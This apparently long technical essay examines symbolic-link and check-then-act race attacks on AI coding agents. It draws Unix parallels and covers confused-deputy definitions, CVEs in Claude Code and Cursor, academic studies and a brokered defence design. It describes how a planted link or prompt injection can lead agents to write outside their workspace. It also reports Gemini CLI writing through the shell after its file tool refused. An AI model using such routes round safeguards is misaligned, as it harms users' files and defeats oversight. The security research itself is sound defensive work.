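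| Exclusive creation or O_TMPFILE | links and files planted where a new file should go | flaws in the use of existing files |
| O_NOFOLLOW | a symbolic link at the end of the path | links earlier in the path, hard links |
| openat() for each name, with O_NOFOLLOW | symbolic links anywhere, changes to directories already opened | hard links, misuse of "..", refusal of harmless links |
| openat2() with RESOLVE_BENEATH | links and ".." that lead outside a directory | hard links, protected files inside the directory |
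| Open as the requesting user, if necessary in a child process | any name that leads to a file the user could not open | files that the program must open with its own authority, programs that already run as the victim, mistakes in switching IDs |
| Suspend the interfering process | known kinds of race, if the victim finishes in time | slowed victims, planted links, checks split between processes |
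| Test the name for symbolic links | links that are there when the test runs, if it looks at the right path | later switches, hard links, often links in parent directories |

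## Do coding agents follow planted links as the old programs did?

Suppose Alice publishes a software project, and Bob downloads it and asks a coding agent to work on it. Alice has no account on Bob's machine, but she can plant a symbolic link there through Git, the program most developers use to copy projects. Git stores links as well as ordinary files, and normally recreates them when Bob downloads the project. If one of these links points to /home/bob/notes and the agent writes to it, the kernel follows the link and the agent changes Bob's notes.

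A coding agent usually runs with the permissions of its user, here Bob, rather than as a setuid program. Bob may write to his own notes, so the kernel allows the change. The closest old case is tcsh run by root.

| | lpr | tcsh | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts the program | Alice | root | Bob |
| Authority the program uses | root's, through the setuid bit | root's | Bob's |
| How the link gets there | lpr creates it for Alice in the spool directory | Alice creates it in /tmp | Git creates it in the workspace |
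| Does Alice need an account on the machine? | yes | yes | no |

The write also crosses a different kind of line. lpr let Alice past the permissions that separate one user from another. The agent writes outside its workspace, which to the kernel is just another of Bob's directories. The limit holds only if the agent's own software enforces it, or if a sandbox does. (A sandbox is a set of restrictions that the kernel applies to a process on top of the usual permissions.)

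Several of the Unix protections therefore give no help against Alice's link.

| Protection | Why the agent can still follow the link |
|---|---|
| Opening the file as the requesting user | the agent already runs as Bob |
| protected_symlinks | Git created the link while running as Bob, so Bob owns it |
| The sticky bit | Alice does not need to remove or rename anything |
| Bishop and Dilger's test of a path | only Bob can change what the name leads to |

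The result of Bishop and Dilger's test depends on who can still change the link. Alice no longer can, but she chose its target before Bob downloaded it.

In some ways Alice is worse off than before. Git does not store hard links, so her project cannot include the kind of link used against xterm and mkdir. The agent normally can't write to root's files either. If Bob runs the agent on his own machine, though, his files may include the keys to other servers and the scripts that run when he logs in.

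Alice also needs the agent to write to the link. Bob's ordinary request may be enough to cause this. Otherwise she can use prompt injection, which here means putting instructions in a file that the agent is likely to read. This can work because language models sometimes follow instructions in text that they should treat only as information.

### Is the agent a confused deputy?

One strict definition excludes Bob's agent. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) uses R for the set of permitted pairs of a person or program and a resource. An agent acts as a confused deputy when

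(user, resource) ∉ R but (agent, resource) ∈ R

The "user" is the authenticated person who started the task. In the paper's example, someone asks a company's assistant for every employee's salary. That person isn't allowed to open the personnel database, but the assistant can, and it answers.

Bob has permission to open every file his agent has permission to open, so the first half of the condition fails. The answer changes if Alice replaces the user in the formula.

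| Whose request counts | May that person write to Bob's notes? | May the agent? | Confused deputy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob's, because he started the task | yes | yes | no |
| Alice's, because she chose where the link leads | no | yes | yes |

The disagreement is about whose request the agent carries out when it writes to the link. Hardy wrote that the Tymshare compiler served two masters. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues, 2026) identifies an agent's masters as the person who installed it and whatever file or tool description it read last.

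The parallel is imperfect because the compiler got some authority from each of its masters, whereas the agent gets none from a downloaded file. But the user who destroyed the billing file had no authority over it either and, like Alice, supplied only a name. Bob's agent is a confused deputy under the broader definition, in which a program uses its authority for someone who lacks it.

*Silent Egress* (2026), a paper about agents that leak data while fetching web pages, accepts the comparison but points out a difference. The classic confused deputy cannot tell which of several parties it is serving, whereas the agent serves one person but cannot reliably tell what that person intended, because the user's request and the web page's text reach the model together. Tymshare's repair, which let the compiler choose between two authorities, would therefore do little for an agent that has only its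 user's authority.

Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, call the confused deputy the clearest way to understand failures of authorization in agents. Their review, which draws on 89 sources, lists three differences from the operating-system case:

1. A language model makes the decision, and its answer depends on the wording of its input and varies from one run to the next.
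2. The authority passes through several parties, such as a user, a company, an agent, its sub-agents and an outside service.
3. The attacker's request arrives inside a document, an email or a tool's output instead of as a direct call to the program.

They illustrate the second and third with a user who asks an agent to summarise invoices. A message in the inbox asks for a payment. The agent forwards the request to a finance agent without mentioning that the user had authorised only reading. The payment service receives a valid credential and cannot detect that the request came from an email.

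The first difference matters less for links than for most attacks on agents. The model may or may not decide to write to project/notes, but if it does, the kernel follows the link every time. The model may never have seen anything suspicious, since an instruction to edit a file in the project is ordinary. The second difference also matters less when an agent works alone on Bob's machine, where the chain may consist only of Bob, the agent and the kernel.

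Some researchers place the fault in the software around the model. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) distinguishes permission to use a tool from permission to make a particular call with particular values. Software that checks only whether the tool is permitted and the values have the right format lets the model decide what it is allowed to do, so if Alice's text has influenced the model, it can influence that decision too.

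Mellafe Zuvic read the public source code of three toolkits for building agents: LangChain with LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three limited which tools an agent could use, but by default none checked the values in each call against a policy. In a test with a simulated payment system, a call sent through LangChain's normal route changed a merchant's payout account to an attacker's. In separate tests, 12 cheaper models attempted an unauthorised action 60% of the time on average, compared with 19% for 15 leading models, so developers cannot rely on the model to refuse.

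These results concern payments, and the toolkits leave such checks to whoever builds the finished product. Checking the values is also harder than it sounds for files, because a policy that allows writes inside the project would approve project/notes by its name, even if it is a link to a file outside the project.

One flaw in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, comes closer to the old setuid cases because it involved two processes on the same machine with different authority. Claude Code could run commands in a sandbox that stopped them from writing outside the workspace. Its main process was not in the sandbox, but it was supposed to ask the user before writing outside the workspace. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-39861* (2026), a copy of the public record, reports that neither process could make such a write alone, but the two could together. A sandboxed command could create a link that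 led out of the workspace, and if the main process later wrote to a path through that link, it followed the link without asking.

The main process thus acted like lpr, which followed a link that an earlier job had left behind. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 2.1.64. NVD's *CVE-2026-39861* (2026), published on 20 April, classifies the flaw as both link following and path traversal, the general term for using a path to escape a directory.

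Hardy's capabilities would prevent Alice's text from using the rest of Bob's authority, which would remove the problem and so settle the argument over definitions. Surapani and colleagues found that some agent designs partly follow this principle, but no framework they reviewed applied it all the way from the user to the final tool.

### Seven of eight agents in 2025

*Takedown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) provides the first systematic evidence on links, from a study of eight widely used coding agents. The researchers withheld the agents' names because vendors had not finished dealing with the reports sent to them. They recorded the messages between each agent and its model, and read or reverse-engineered the code. For two agents, part of the code ran on the vendor's servers, so the researchers could only observe what the agent did.

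They tested whether each agent would read and write files inside and outside the workspace, and whether it mattered how the path got there.

| Route to a file outside the workspace | Agents that failed to protect it |
|---|---|
| Reading it by its own path, without approval | 3 of 8 |
| Writing to it by its own path, without approval | 1 of 8 |
| Reaching it through a symbolic link in the workspace | 7 of 8 |

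Most of the agents had some limit on outside files, but it failed when the path went through a link. Smarty's list of trusted directories failed in the same way.

The figure of seven includes one agent that had no file tools of its own and used terminal commands instead, so its entry is blank in the detailed results for file tools. Counting only agents with file tools, six of seven mishandled links.

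The attacker in these tests could control files in the workspace but had no access to the rest of the machine. Lee and colleagues call an entirely malicious workspace a strong assumption, because a malicious project can often run code by other means. They also consider a weaker attacker who controls only one third-party module inside a benign project and could still plant a link.

Across the whole study, the researchers ran commands of their choice on five agents and extracted data from four, all without the user's approval. They combined several weaknesses, so these totals do not measure the danger of links alone. Because the agents are anonymous, nobody outside the study can tell which have since been fixed.

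### Checks that used the wrong path

Public records show the same mistake in Claude Code, which lets users write deny rules listing files the agent must not open. If a rule blocked /etc/passwd and the project contained a link to it called "accounts", Claude Code looked for "accounts" in the deny rules, did not find it and opened the file.

GCVE's *CVE-2025-59829* (2025) records this flaw in versions before 1.0.120. Four months later a second record, NVD's *CVE-2026-25724* (2026), covered versions before 2.1.7. It is worded slightly differently, saying that Claude Code had failed to "strictly enforce" the rules when it went through a link. That suggests the first fix missed some cases, although neither record explains how the two flaws were related. GCVE's *GHSA-4Q92-RFM6-2CQX* (2026), a copy of the advisory, adds that users with automatic updates received the second fix.

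GitHub, which issued both records, scored the severity of each flaw at 2.3 out of 10, or "low", while NVD scored the first at 6.5, or "medium". They used different versions of the scale, but they also disagreed about the harm, since GitHub rated the loss of confidentiality low and NVD rated it high. Both assumed that the attack needed some involvement from the user.

The flaw in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, was more severe because it allowed writing. Cursor resolved a path before writing to check that it stayed inside the workspace. But according to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-50549* (2026), if this failed, Cursor went back to the original path and wrote to the file without asking for approval. The original path was the name of a link inside the workspace, so it looked safe. An agent under an attacker's influence could then write to any file that the user could change, and eventually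 run commands outside Cursor's sandbox. INCIBE lists severity scores of 9.3 and 9.8 on the two versions of the scale.

When a program fails to resolve a path, it has not established where the path leads. The Linux call openat2() returns an error in that case, but Cursor treated the path as permitted. Cursor 3.0 fixed the flaw.

| Record | Product | What went wrong | Fixed in | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
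| CVE-2025-59829 | Claude Code | compared the link's name with the deny rules | 1.0.120 | October 2025 |
| CVE-2026-25724 | Claude Code | did not strictly enforce deny rules through links | 2.1.7 | February 2026 |
| CVE-2026-39861 | Claude Code | followed a link made by a sandboxed command | 2.1.64 | April 2026 |
| CVE-2026-50549 | Cursor | used the unresolved path when resolution failed | 3.0 | June 2026 |

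None of these four flaws depended on winning a race. In these records, the link could already be in place when the agent looked, so the flaws resemble lpr's leftover link more than xterm's 3-microsecond gap. They still fit the general pattern described by Hegelich and colleagues, who call many serious failures of coding agents classical problems that agents have sped up, and who list "symlink races" first. Commey (2026), in *Names Are Not Objects*, finds the same root cause in many other attacks on agents, in which a check approves a name and a later step reaches something else.

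### How Claude Code treats links now

Anthropic has since changed the rules. According to the documentation that Anthropic had online at the end of October 2026, Claude Code checks two paths whenever a request goes through a symbolic link: the one the agent asked for, and the file it resolves to. If A is the set of paths that an allow rule covers and D is the set that a deny rule covers, then

- the allow rule applies only if requested ∈ A **and** resolved ∈ A
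- the deny rule applies if requested ∈ D **or** resolved ∈ D

Both rules favor refusal. Suppose Bob allows reading in his project directory and denies all access to ~/.ssh, where he keeps his keys for logging in to other machines.

| Path the agent asks for | Where it leads | Does the allow rule apply? | Does the deny rule apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| project/readme | the same file | yes | no |
| project/key | a private key in ~/.ssh | no | yes, so Claude Code refuses |
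| project/shared | a file in another of Bob's projects | no | no |

In the last row neither rule settles the question, and Claude Code's other settings determine whether it asks Bob.

Claude Code's editing tools now refuse to write to a path that is itself a link, and they direct the model to the link's target. If Claude Code cannot work out where a path leads, its file tools refuse the operation, whereas Cursor allowed it. When a tool opens an approved file, it also checks that the path still resolves to the same place.

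Until version 2.1.268, a deny rule that Bob wrote using a directory's linked name did not cover the same directory under its real name. On macOS, for example, /etc is a link to /private/etc, so a rule for /etc did not protect files that the agent requested through /private/etc.

According to the documentation, deny rules cover Claude Code's own file tools and the file commands it recognises in a shell, but not programs that open files themselves, such as a script the agent runs to test Bob's project. Anthropic tells users to turn on the sandbox for protection against every process.

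### Limits on tools and limits on processes

In *Ring-0 by Default* (October 2026), Li, Huang and colleagues found the same limit in three products. They looked in coding agents for counterparts to 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks. They judged that 65 were missing, most of them protections, and that only 11 had a full equivalent. They then ran thirteen experiments on Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI to test points that the documentation left unclear.

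The experiments showed that access checks applied only to individual tools. Even when the tool for writing files was restricted, the process as a whole could still do whatever the user could do. A Unix kernel, by contrast, checks every attempt to open a file, no matter which program or library makes the call.

Li and colleagues measure such checks against three criteria that James Anderson set out in 1972 for a reference monitor, the part of a system that allows or denies every access. Nobody should be able to bypass the monitor or tamper with it, and it should be possible to verify that it works. A path check inside one tool fails the first criterion if another tool can reach the same file. An instruction in the agent's prompt to stay in the workspace meets none of the criteria, because it depends on the model following it.

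The study's title overstates the point a little. Ring 0 is the processor's most privileged level, where the kernel runs, but an agent that Bob starts has only Bob's authority, and the kernel still protects root's files from it. The title refers to the agent's lack of a second, lower level of authority for text it does not trust. The agent acts with the same permissions whether it is following a sentence from Alice's project or a request from Bob, and its sub-agents inherit those permissions.

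The experiments tested whether a boundary held, not how often an attack would succeed. All three products also offer a sandbox, which does limit the whole process, but only if that process runs inside it. In the April flaw, Claude Code's main process ran outside the sandbox and followed the link.

### Who is responsible for a link in a trusted directory?

*GhostApproval*, a July 2026 report from the cloud security company Wiz, found that a link in a malicious project could cause six coding assistants to write outside the workspace. In several of them, the approval prompt showed the link's name but not the file it pointed to.

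| Assistant | Status when Wiz published |
|---|---|
| Amazon Q Developer | fixed in language server 1.69.0 (CVE-2026-12958) |
| Google Antigravity | fixed on 22 May 2026 |
| Cursor | fixed in version 3.0 (CVE-2026-50549) |
| Augment | vendor acknowledged the report, no fix announced |
| Windsurf | vendor acknowledged the report, no fix announced |
| Claude Code | Anthropic rejected the report |

Wiz and INCIBE give the same CVE number for Cursor but describe different failures. Wiz says the user accepts a change without seeing its true destination, while INCIBE says Cursor never asks for approval. Both say version 3.0 fixes the problem.

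Anthropic replied that the case was outside its threat model, the set of attackers and situations it designs the product to guard against. Before Claude Code starts work in a directory, the user must confirm that they trust it. In the case Wiz described, the user had done so and then approved the edit, so in Anthropic's view Claude Code had acted within what the user allowed.

Wiz answers that consent requires accurate information. If the prompt names a project settings file but the write goes to a file that controls who can log in, the user has not agreed to that write. Wiz adds that most of the vendors treated the problem as a vulnerability, but it does not claim to have the final answer. It describes a design choice between making the tool protect people from deceptive projects and leaving people to recognise such projects themselves.

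Anthropic's view has some support outside the company. Lee and colleagues note that a malicious workspace is a familiar threat to ordinary code editors and can often cause harm without any agent. If Bob builds or tests Alice's project, he runs her code with his own authority, so she hardly needs a link. Most of the risk comes from trusting the project in the first place, so it makes sense to ask Bob about trust at the start.

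But their weaker attacker, who controls only one module in an honest project, makes that decision harder for Bob. He may have good reason to trust the people who run the project and may never have looked at the module. With a link, his trust also has to cover a write outside the directory he was asked about.

Anthropic did accept the other link flaws in Claude Code as vulnerabilities, and the difference may be what the user had permitted. In the two deny-rule cases, the agent opened a file that the user had forbidden. In the sandbox case, it wrote outside the workspace without asking. In the Wiz case, the user had said yes. Treating that case differently is consistent if a "yes" counts regardless of what the prompt displayed, which Wiz disputes.

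The two companies also give different dates for a warning that Claude Code now shows. Wiz submitted its report on 14 February 2026 and lists 2.1.42 as the affected version. It says versions from 2.1.173 onwards resolve links and warn the user before writing to sensitive files. Anthropic told Wiz on 7 July that it had added the warning after an internal review and shipped it in version 2.1.32 on 5 February, nine days before Wiz's report. Since 2.1.42 came after 2.1.32, both accounts can be correct only if the warning existed but did not appear in the case Wiz tested.

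## Can an agent be made to act on the file it checked?

The links in the previous section were already in place when the agent looked. A race depends on a gap between checking a file and acting on it, and this gap is long in coding agents. Suppose Bob asks an agent to read a script called deploy.sh and run it if it looks safe. The agent reads the file in one tool call (a request from the model for the surrounding software to do something), the model works out the next step, and the agent runs the file in a second tool call. The kernel looks up the name again for each call, so if someone replaces the file in between, Bob's machine runs a script that the model never read.

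Alice gains from this only if she can change the file but doesn't already have all of Bob's permissions, since with them she wouldn't need to trick the agent. She might share a directory with him, or a program from her project might be running in a sandbox that lets it write only in the workspace.

### Seconds instead of microseconds

The two calls that made xterm unsafe took about 3 microseconds together on Linux. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, measured an average of 1.70 seconds between two tool calls, more than 500,000 times as long. Agents that operate a desktop by taking screenshots and clicking can be slower still. Xu (2026), in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, recorded gaps of 3.18 to 13.23 seconds, with a mean of 6.51, over ten tasks with Claude Opus 4.6. The model's own computation causes this delay, so an attacker doesn't need the mazes of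 directories that Unix attackers built to gain a few milliseconds.

Few researchers have studied these races. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) covers 39 papers, only two of which are on the subject, one by Lilienthal and Hong.

Their benchmark, TOCTOU-Bench, adapts an existing set of 97 tasks in which an agent handles banking, Slack messages, travel and office work such as email. They removed tasks about prompt injection and tasks with fewer than two tool calls, which left 66. For each one, they checked by hand whether a later call in the correct sequence relied on something an earlier call had read. They labelled 56 of the 66 as open to a race.

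They then tried three defences with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the model.

| Defence | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the user's request | discourages plans that check first and act later | vulnerable plans fell from 55 to 53 |
| Detector | looks for pairs of calls that GPT-4o marked as risky from the tools' descriptions | found 25% of vulnerable cases in the reference sequences and 14% in the agent's own |
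| Fusing | replaces a risky pair of calls with one combined tool | the average gap fell from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds |

The detector missed at least three quarters of the cases. Its overall scores were 0.62 and 0.57, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. A detector that caught the same share of cases with no false alarms would score about the same, so the main fault was probably the missed cases. Lilienthal and Hong blame the tool descriptions, which contain nothing about the user's request or the agent's plan.

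Fusing two calls saves time because the model no longer interprets the first result before making the second. Lilienthal and Hong describe a fused call as atomic, but the gap they measured with the Slack tools was 0.07 seconds, still more than 20,000 times as long as xterm's. Fusing would not help Bob with deploy.sh, because the model has to read the script before deciding whether to run it.

They also tested all three defences together on the 66 tasks. The average gap fell from 1.77 to 0.08 seconds, and the share of executed runs that contained a vulnerable sequence fell from 12% to 8%. A vulnerable sequence is an opportunity for a race, not a successful attack. If each task ran once, the drop was small, from about eight runs to five.

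The 12% is also hard to reconcile with the finding that 55 of 66 plans (83%) were vulnerable. It may include only the runs that the detector flagged, since 14% of 55 is also about eight. In that case, many of the other runs were vulnerable too.

The benchmark supports the claim that long gaps are common in agents' work, if the researchers' labels are right. It is weaker evidence about coding agents, because it used a single model from 2024 and office tasks instead of shell commands.

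### Web pages that change before the click

The other study in Rashidi's survey, *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), did test what happens when a web page changes after an agent looks at it but before the agent acts. The tests covered ten open-source agents on nine specially built web pages and five real websites.

| What changes | Example | Agents that failed |
|---|---|---|
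| The layout | a subscription box appears over the button for an article | 7 of 10 |
| A value | a ticket rises from $500 to $700 when the user's limit is $600 | 10 of 10 |
| A time limit | a one-time password expires before the agent submits it | 10 of 10 |

The three agents that handled layout changes selected a button by its identity in the page's structure, while the others clicked at screen coordinates. Coordinates resemble a path name because they lead to whatever is there when they are used. A reference to the button is closer to a file descriptor, but it gives no protection if the same button now buys a more expensive ticket.

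Jiang and colleagues repaired one of the agents by adding software that recorded changes to the page while the model was processing. The software cancelled the action if it found a change immediately before the click. The unmodified agent failed in all 14 cases, and a written warning to the model made no measurable difference. With the repair, the agent passed all ten runs of each case.

A window of about 0.13 seconds remained between the last check and the click, compared with about 10 seconds before. Suppose the model's thinking time is spread evenly between a and b seconds, and the window lasts w seconds. An attacker who has to choose the moment in advance then succeeds with a probability of at most

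w / (b − a)

For thinking times of 10 to 15 seconds, this gives 0.13 / 5, or 2.6%. In practice, the attacker succeeded twice in 1,000 attempts with a fixed delay and three times in 1,000 with random delays.

The formula assumes that the attacker can't tell when the model finishes thinking. Dean and Hu's defence for files depended on a similar assumption and failed once attackers could observe the program and slow it down. The browser tests didn't include such an attacker.

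To eliminate the gap between check and click, the browser would have to carry out a click only if a stated condition still held. According to Jiang and colleagues, browsers offer no such operation. File systems have long had a few operations of this kind, such as exclusive creation.

### When the contents change but the name does not

A descriptor ensures a program returns to the same file, but someone else may have edited that file in the meantime. In the tests by Li and colleagues, Claude Code's writing tool would not overwrite a file that had changed since the agent read it. The writing tools of Codex CLI and Gemini CLI had no such check, and neither did shell commands in any of the three products.

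The missing check did no damage in tests with a real model, which preserved the other person's edit in all 99 valid runs, either by reading the file again or by adding to the end. That is reassuring about the model tested, but nothing in the software would have stopped another model from overwriting the edit.

Databases have long handled this problem by giving each record a version number and accepting a change only if the number is still the one the program read. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, tested this with 3,456 actions that three small language models proposed for simulated computer systems. When the model supplied the expected version number, 4.9% of decisions led to an unsafe change, but none did when the surrounding software recorded the number as it served the data.

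The models sometimes copied the version number wrongly. If a record is at version 17 but the model writes 18, and a change then moves the record to version 18, the check succeeds when it should fail. A coding agent's software should therefore keep its own record of which file it read and what the file contained, instead of relying on the model to report them.

Version checks also stop harmless work. In a separate test on a real database, a version check blocked 80% of actions that were still safe. A check on the facts that mattered, such as whether an approval still stood, blocked none of them, but it missed all five hazards that depended on facts the researchers had not included in it.

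### A broker that opens files for the agent

Commey designed ZTAC, a system that applies the old fixes for file-name attacks to agents. The agent runs in a sandbox where it cannot open workspace files directly. It sends each request to a separate program, the broker, which decides whether to allow the request and, if so, carries it out.

Suppose Bob's project contains a symbolic link called "config" that leads to settings/app.txt, and the agent asks to read "config". The broker handles the request in five steps:

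1. It resolves the name to settings/app.txt, confirms that this lies inside the workspace, and records the file's device and inode numbers.
2. It applies its rules to settings/app.txt. If the link had led to a file of passwords, the request would have waited for Bob's approval, and Bob would have seen that file's real name. A file with more than one hard link also needs approval, because the broker does not know its other names.
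3. It opens the workspace directory, then "settings", then "app.txt", using openat() with O_NOFOLLOW each time. The resolved path should contain no links, so if the broker meets one, someone has added it since step 1 and the request fails.
4. It compares the inode of the file it has opened with the one it recorded, and stops if they differ.
5. It reads the file through the descriptor and returns the text to the agent.

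Because the broker resolves the path first, O_NOFOLLOW does not get in the way of a useful link like "config".

If the agent asks to write to "config", the broker resolves the name again and applies its write rules. It walks to "settings" in the same way and puts the new text in a temporary file there. If "app.txt" still has the recorded inode, the broker renames the temporary file over "app.txt".

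If someone has put a symbolic link at "app.txt" by then, the rename replaces the link and does not change its target. A hard link, which openat2() would not stop, can't redirect the write either, because "app.txt" now refers to a new inode and the old file keeps its contents under its other name.

The last check and the rename are separate system calls, so there is a small gap between them. Nothing the agent started can act in that gap, because the broker handles one request at a time and the programs it starts cannot leave other processes running. But if Bob saves the file from his own editor during the gap, the broker may overwrite his version.

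ZTAC is a prototype by one author and runs on macOS. On Linux, a single openat2() call could replace much of the walk.

### What the tests showed

Commey tested ZTAC with 74 scripted attacks and checked the results, such as whether a file had changed or a secret had left the machine. The attacks covered much more than file paths, including network access and forged approvals. The table compares ZTAC with simpler arrangements and shows how much ordinary work each could still do.

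| Arrangement | File-system attacks that succeeded, of 15 | All attacks that succeeded, of 74 | Ordinary operations completed, of 46 | Longer workflows completed, of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 15 | 74 | 46 | 7 |
| A list of allowed tools and commands | 11 | 66 | 46 | 7 |
| The same list, plus a sandbox for commands | 7 | 56 | 46 | 7 |
| The broker, without a sandbox around the agent | 0 | 12 | 43 | 4 |
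| Full ZTAC | 0 | 2 | 43 | 4 |

Full ZTAC blocked 58 attacks and held 14 for a person to review, so its result partly depends on that person refusing them. The two attacks that succeeded hid a secret in messages to an address the rules allowed, and no check on file paths could have prevented that.

Losing three of seven workflows is a serious drawback for a coding agent. ZTAC stops programs from starting other programs, which many build tools need to do. It also blocked a common form of Git commit and the setup of a Python virtual environment (a separate set of packages for one project). The delay matters much less, because a request to the broker that involved no real work took about 4 milliseconds, compared with the seconds a model takes to respond.

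Commey also removed individual protections to see which ones mattered.

| Protection removed | Additional attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Applying the rules to the resolved file instead of the requested name | 5 |
| Opening the path one name at a time | 0 |
| Stopping programs from starting other processes | 0 |
| Both the step-by-step opening and the ban on other processes | 1 |

Resolving the path before the decision made the largest difference of these. It handles links that already exist, like those in the product flaws of 2025 and 2026.

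The step-by-step opening and the ban on other processes both guard against a race in which a leftover process replaces a directory during a read. The attack worked in all ten trials with both defences removed and in none with either one in place. Zero successes in ten trials is limited evidence, since an attack that works one time in ten would fail all ten about a third of the time. The step-by-step opening would matter more in a version that let build tools start other processes.

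The comparison has other limits. Commey wrote both the attacks and the defence, used one small Python project and no real coding agent, and imitated commercial command sandboxes instead of running them.

### The same mistakes inside the broker

While building the tests and reviewing the code, Commey found eight flaws in ZTAC itself. Seven involved a gap between a name and what it referred to, and several closely resemble the Unix cases.

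| Flaw | Repair |
|---|---|
| The broker used O_NOFOLLOW only for the last name in a path, so it could follow a link that replaced a directory | open each name in turn |
| An approval to read a harmless file through a link stayed valid after the link changed | tie the approval to the resolved file |
| The broker held files with several hard links for review, but the programs it started could read them | start no program while the workspace contains such a file |
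| A rule protected the files in a directory, but a program could create them elsewhere and rename that directory | protect the directory's name as well |
| A rule missed a new file if its name used different capital letters, which macOS normally ignores | compare names without regard to case |

The repair for hard links also rejects harmless projects, because Git can create hard links when someone copies a repository on the same machine.

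Commey fixed all eight, and none of them shows that the design is wrong. But Commey made this kind of mistake seven times while trying to eliminate it, so other developers who check paths in many separate places will probably make it too.

### Shell commands look up their own paths

The broker's walk protects files the broker opens itself. If the agent runs "cp config backup", cp receives two names and looks them up with its own system calls. The agent's software could resolve "config" in advance and pass the real path, but cp would look that path up again.

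*Taking Time Out of TOCTOU* (2026) describes the same difficulty in the software that sets up containers, which are isolated environments for running programs. That software may check a path and then pass it to mount(), which takes names, so the kernel resolves the path a second time. Linux now has alternatives to mount() that accept descriptors. Most shell commands have no such alternative, but a command that reads standard input can be given an open file, as in the repair for lp that Larsen relayed.

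A model can also turn to the shell when a file tool refuses a request. Li and colleagues set Gemini CLI to run without asking for approval. Its file tool still rejected writes outside the workspace, including writes through symbolic links. In all five runs with a real model, the agent wrote the file through the shell, in four of them after the file tool had refused.

The command can still get around a supervising program that only watches its system calls. The supervisor can pause a call to open(), read the path from the command's memory and then let the call continue. But the kernel then reads the path again, and another part of the command may have changed it by then. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) therefore keeps path names out of its supervisor's decisions. It leaves file rules to Landlock, a Linux feature that lets the kernel limit which directories a process can use. Landlock can't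 exclude one secret file from a directory that it otherwise allows, which is one reason Commey has not moved ZTAC to Linux.

| Old repair | In the agent's own file tools | In shell commands |
|---|---|---|
| Open once and use the descriptor | works within a tool call | works only if the command accepts an open file |
| Open each name in turn, or use openat2() | works | the command would have to do this itself |
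| Exclusive creation, or replacement by renaming | works | depends on how the command was written |
| Check again just before acting | shortens the gap | shortens the gap |
| Suspend whoever interferes | would have to last as long as the model thinks | the same |
| Let the kernel limit which files a process can reach | works | works, but the command may still act on a different file within those limits |

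Suspending other processes was tolerable when xterm needed only a few microseconds, but doing so for an agent could freeze Bob's editor for several seconds at a time.

The kernel's limits would not stop the agent from running a replaced deploy.sh either, because both the script that the model read and its replacement are inside the workspace. The agent's software could instead save a copy of the exact text that the model read, in a directory nobody else can change, and run that copy. This would work for a script that stands alone, but if deploy.sh starts other scripts from the project, the shell will still look those up by name when it reaches them.
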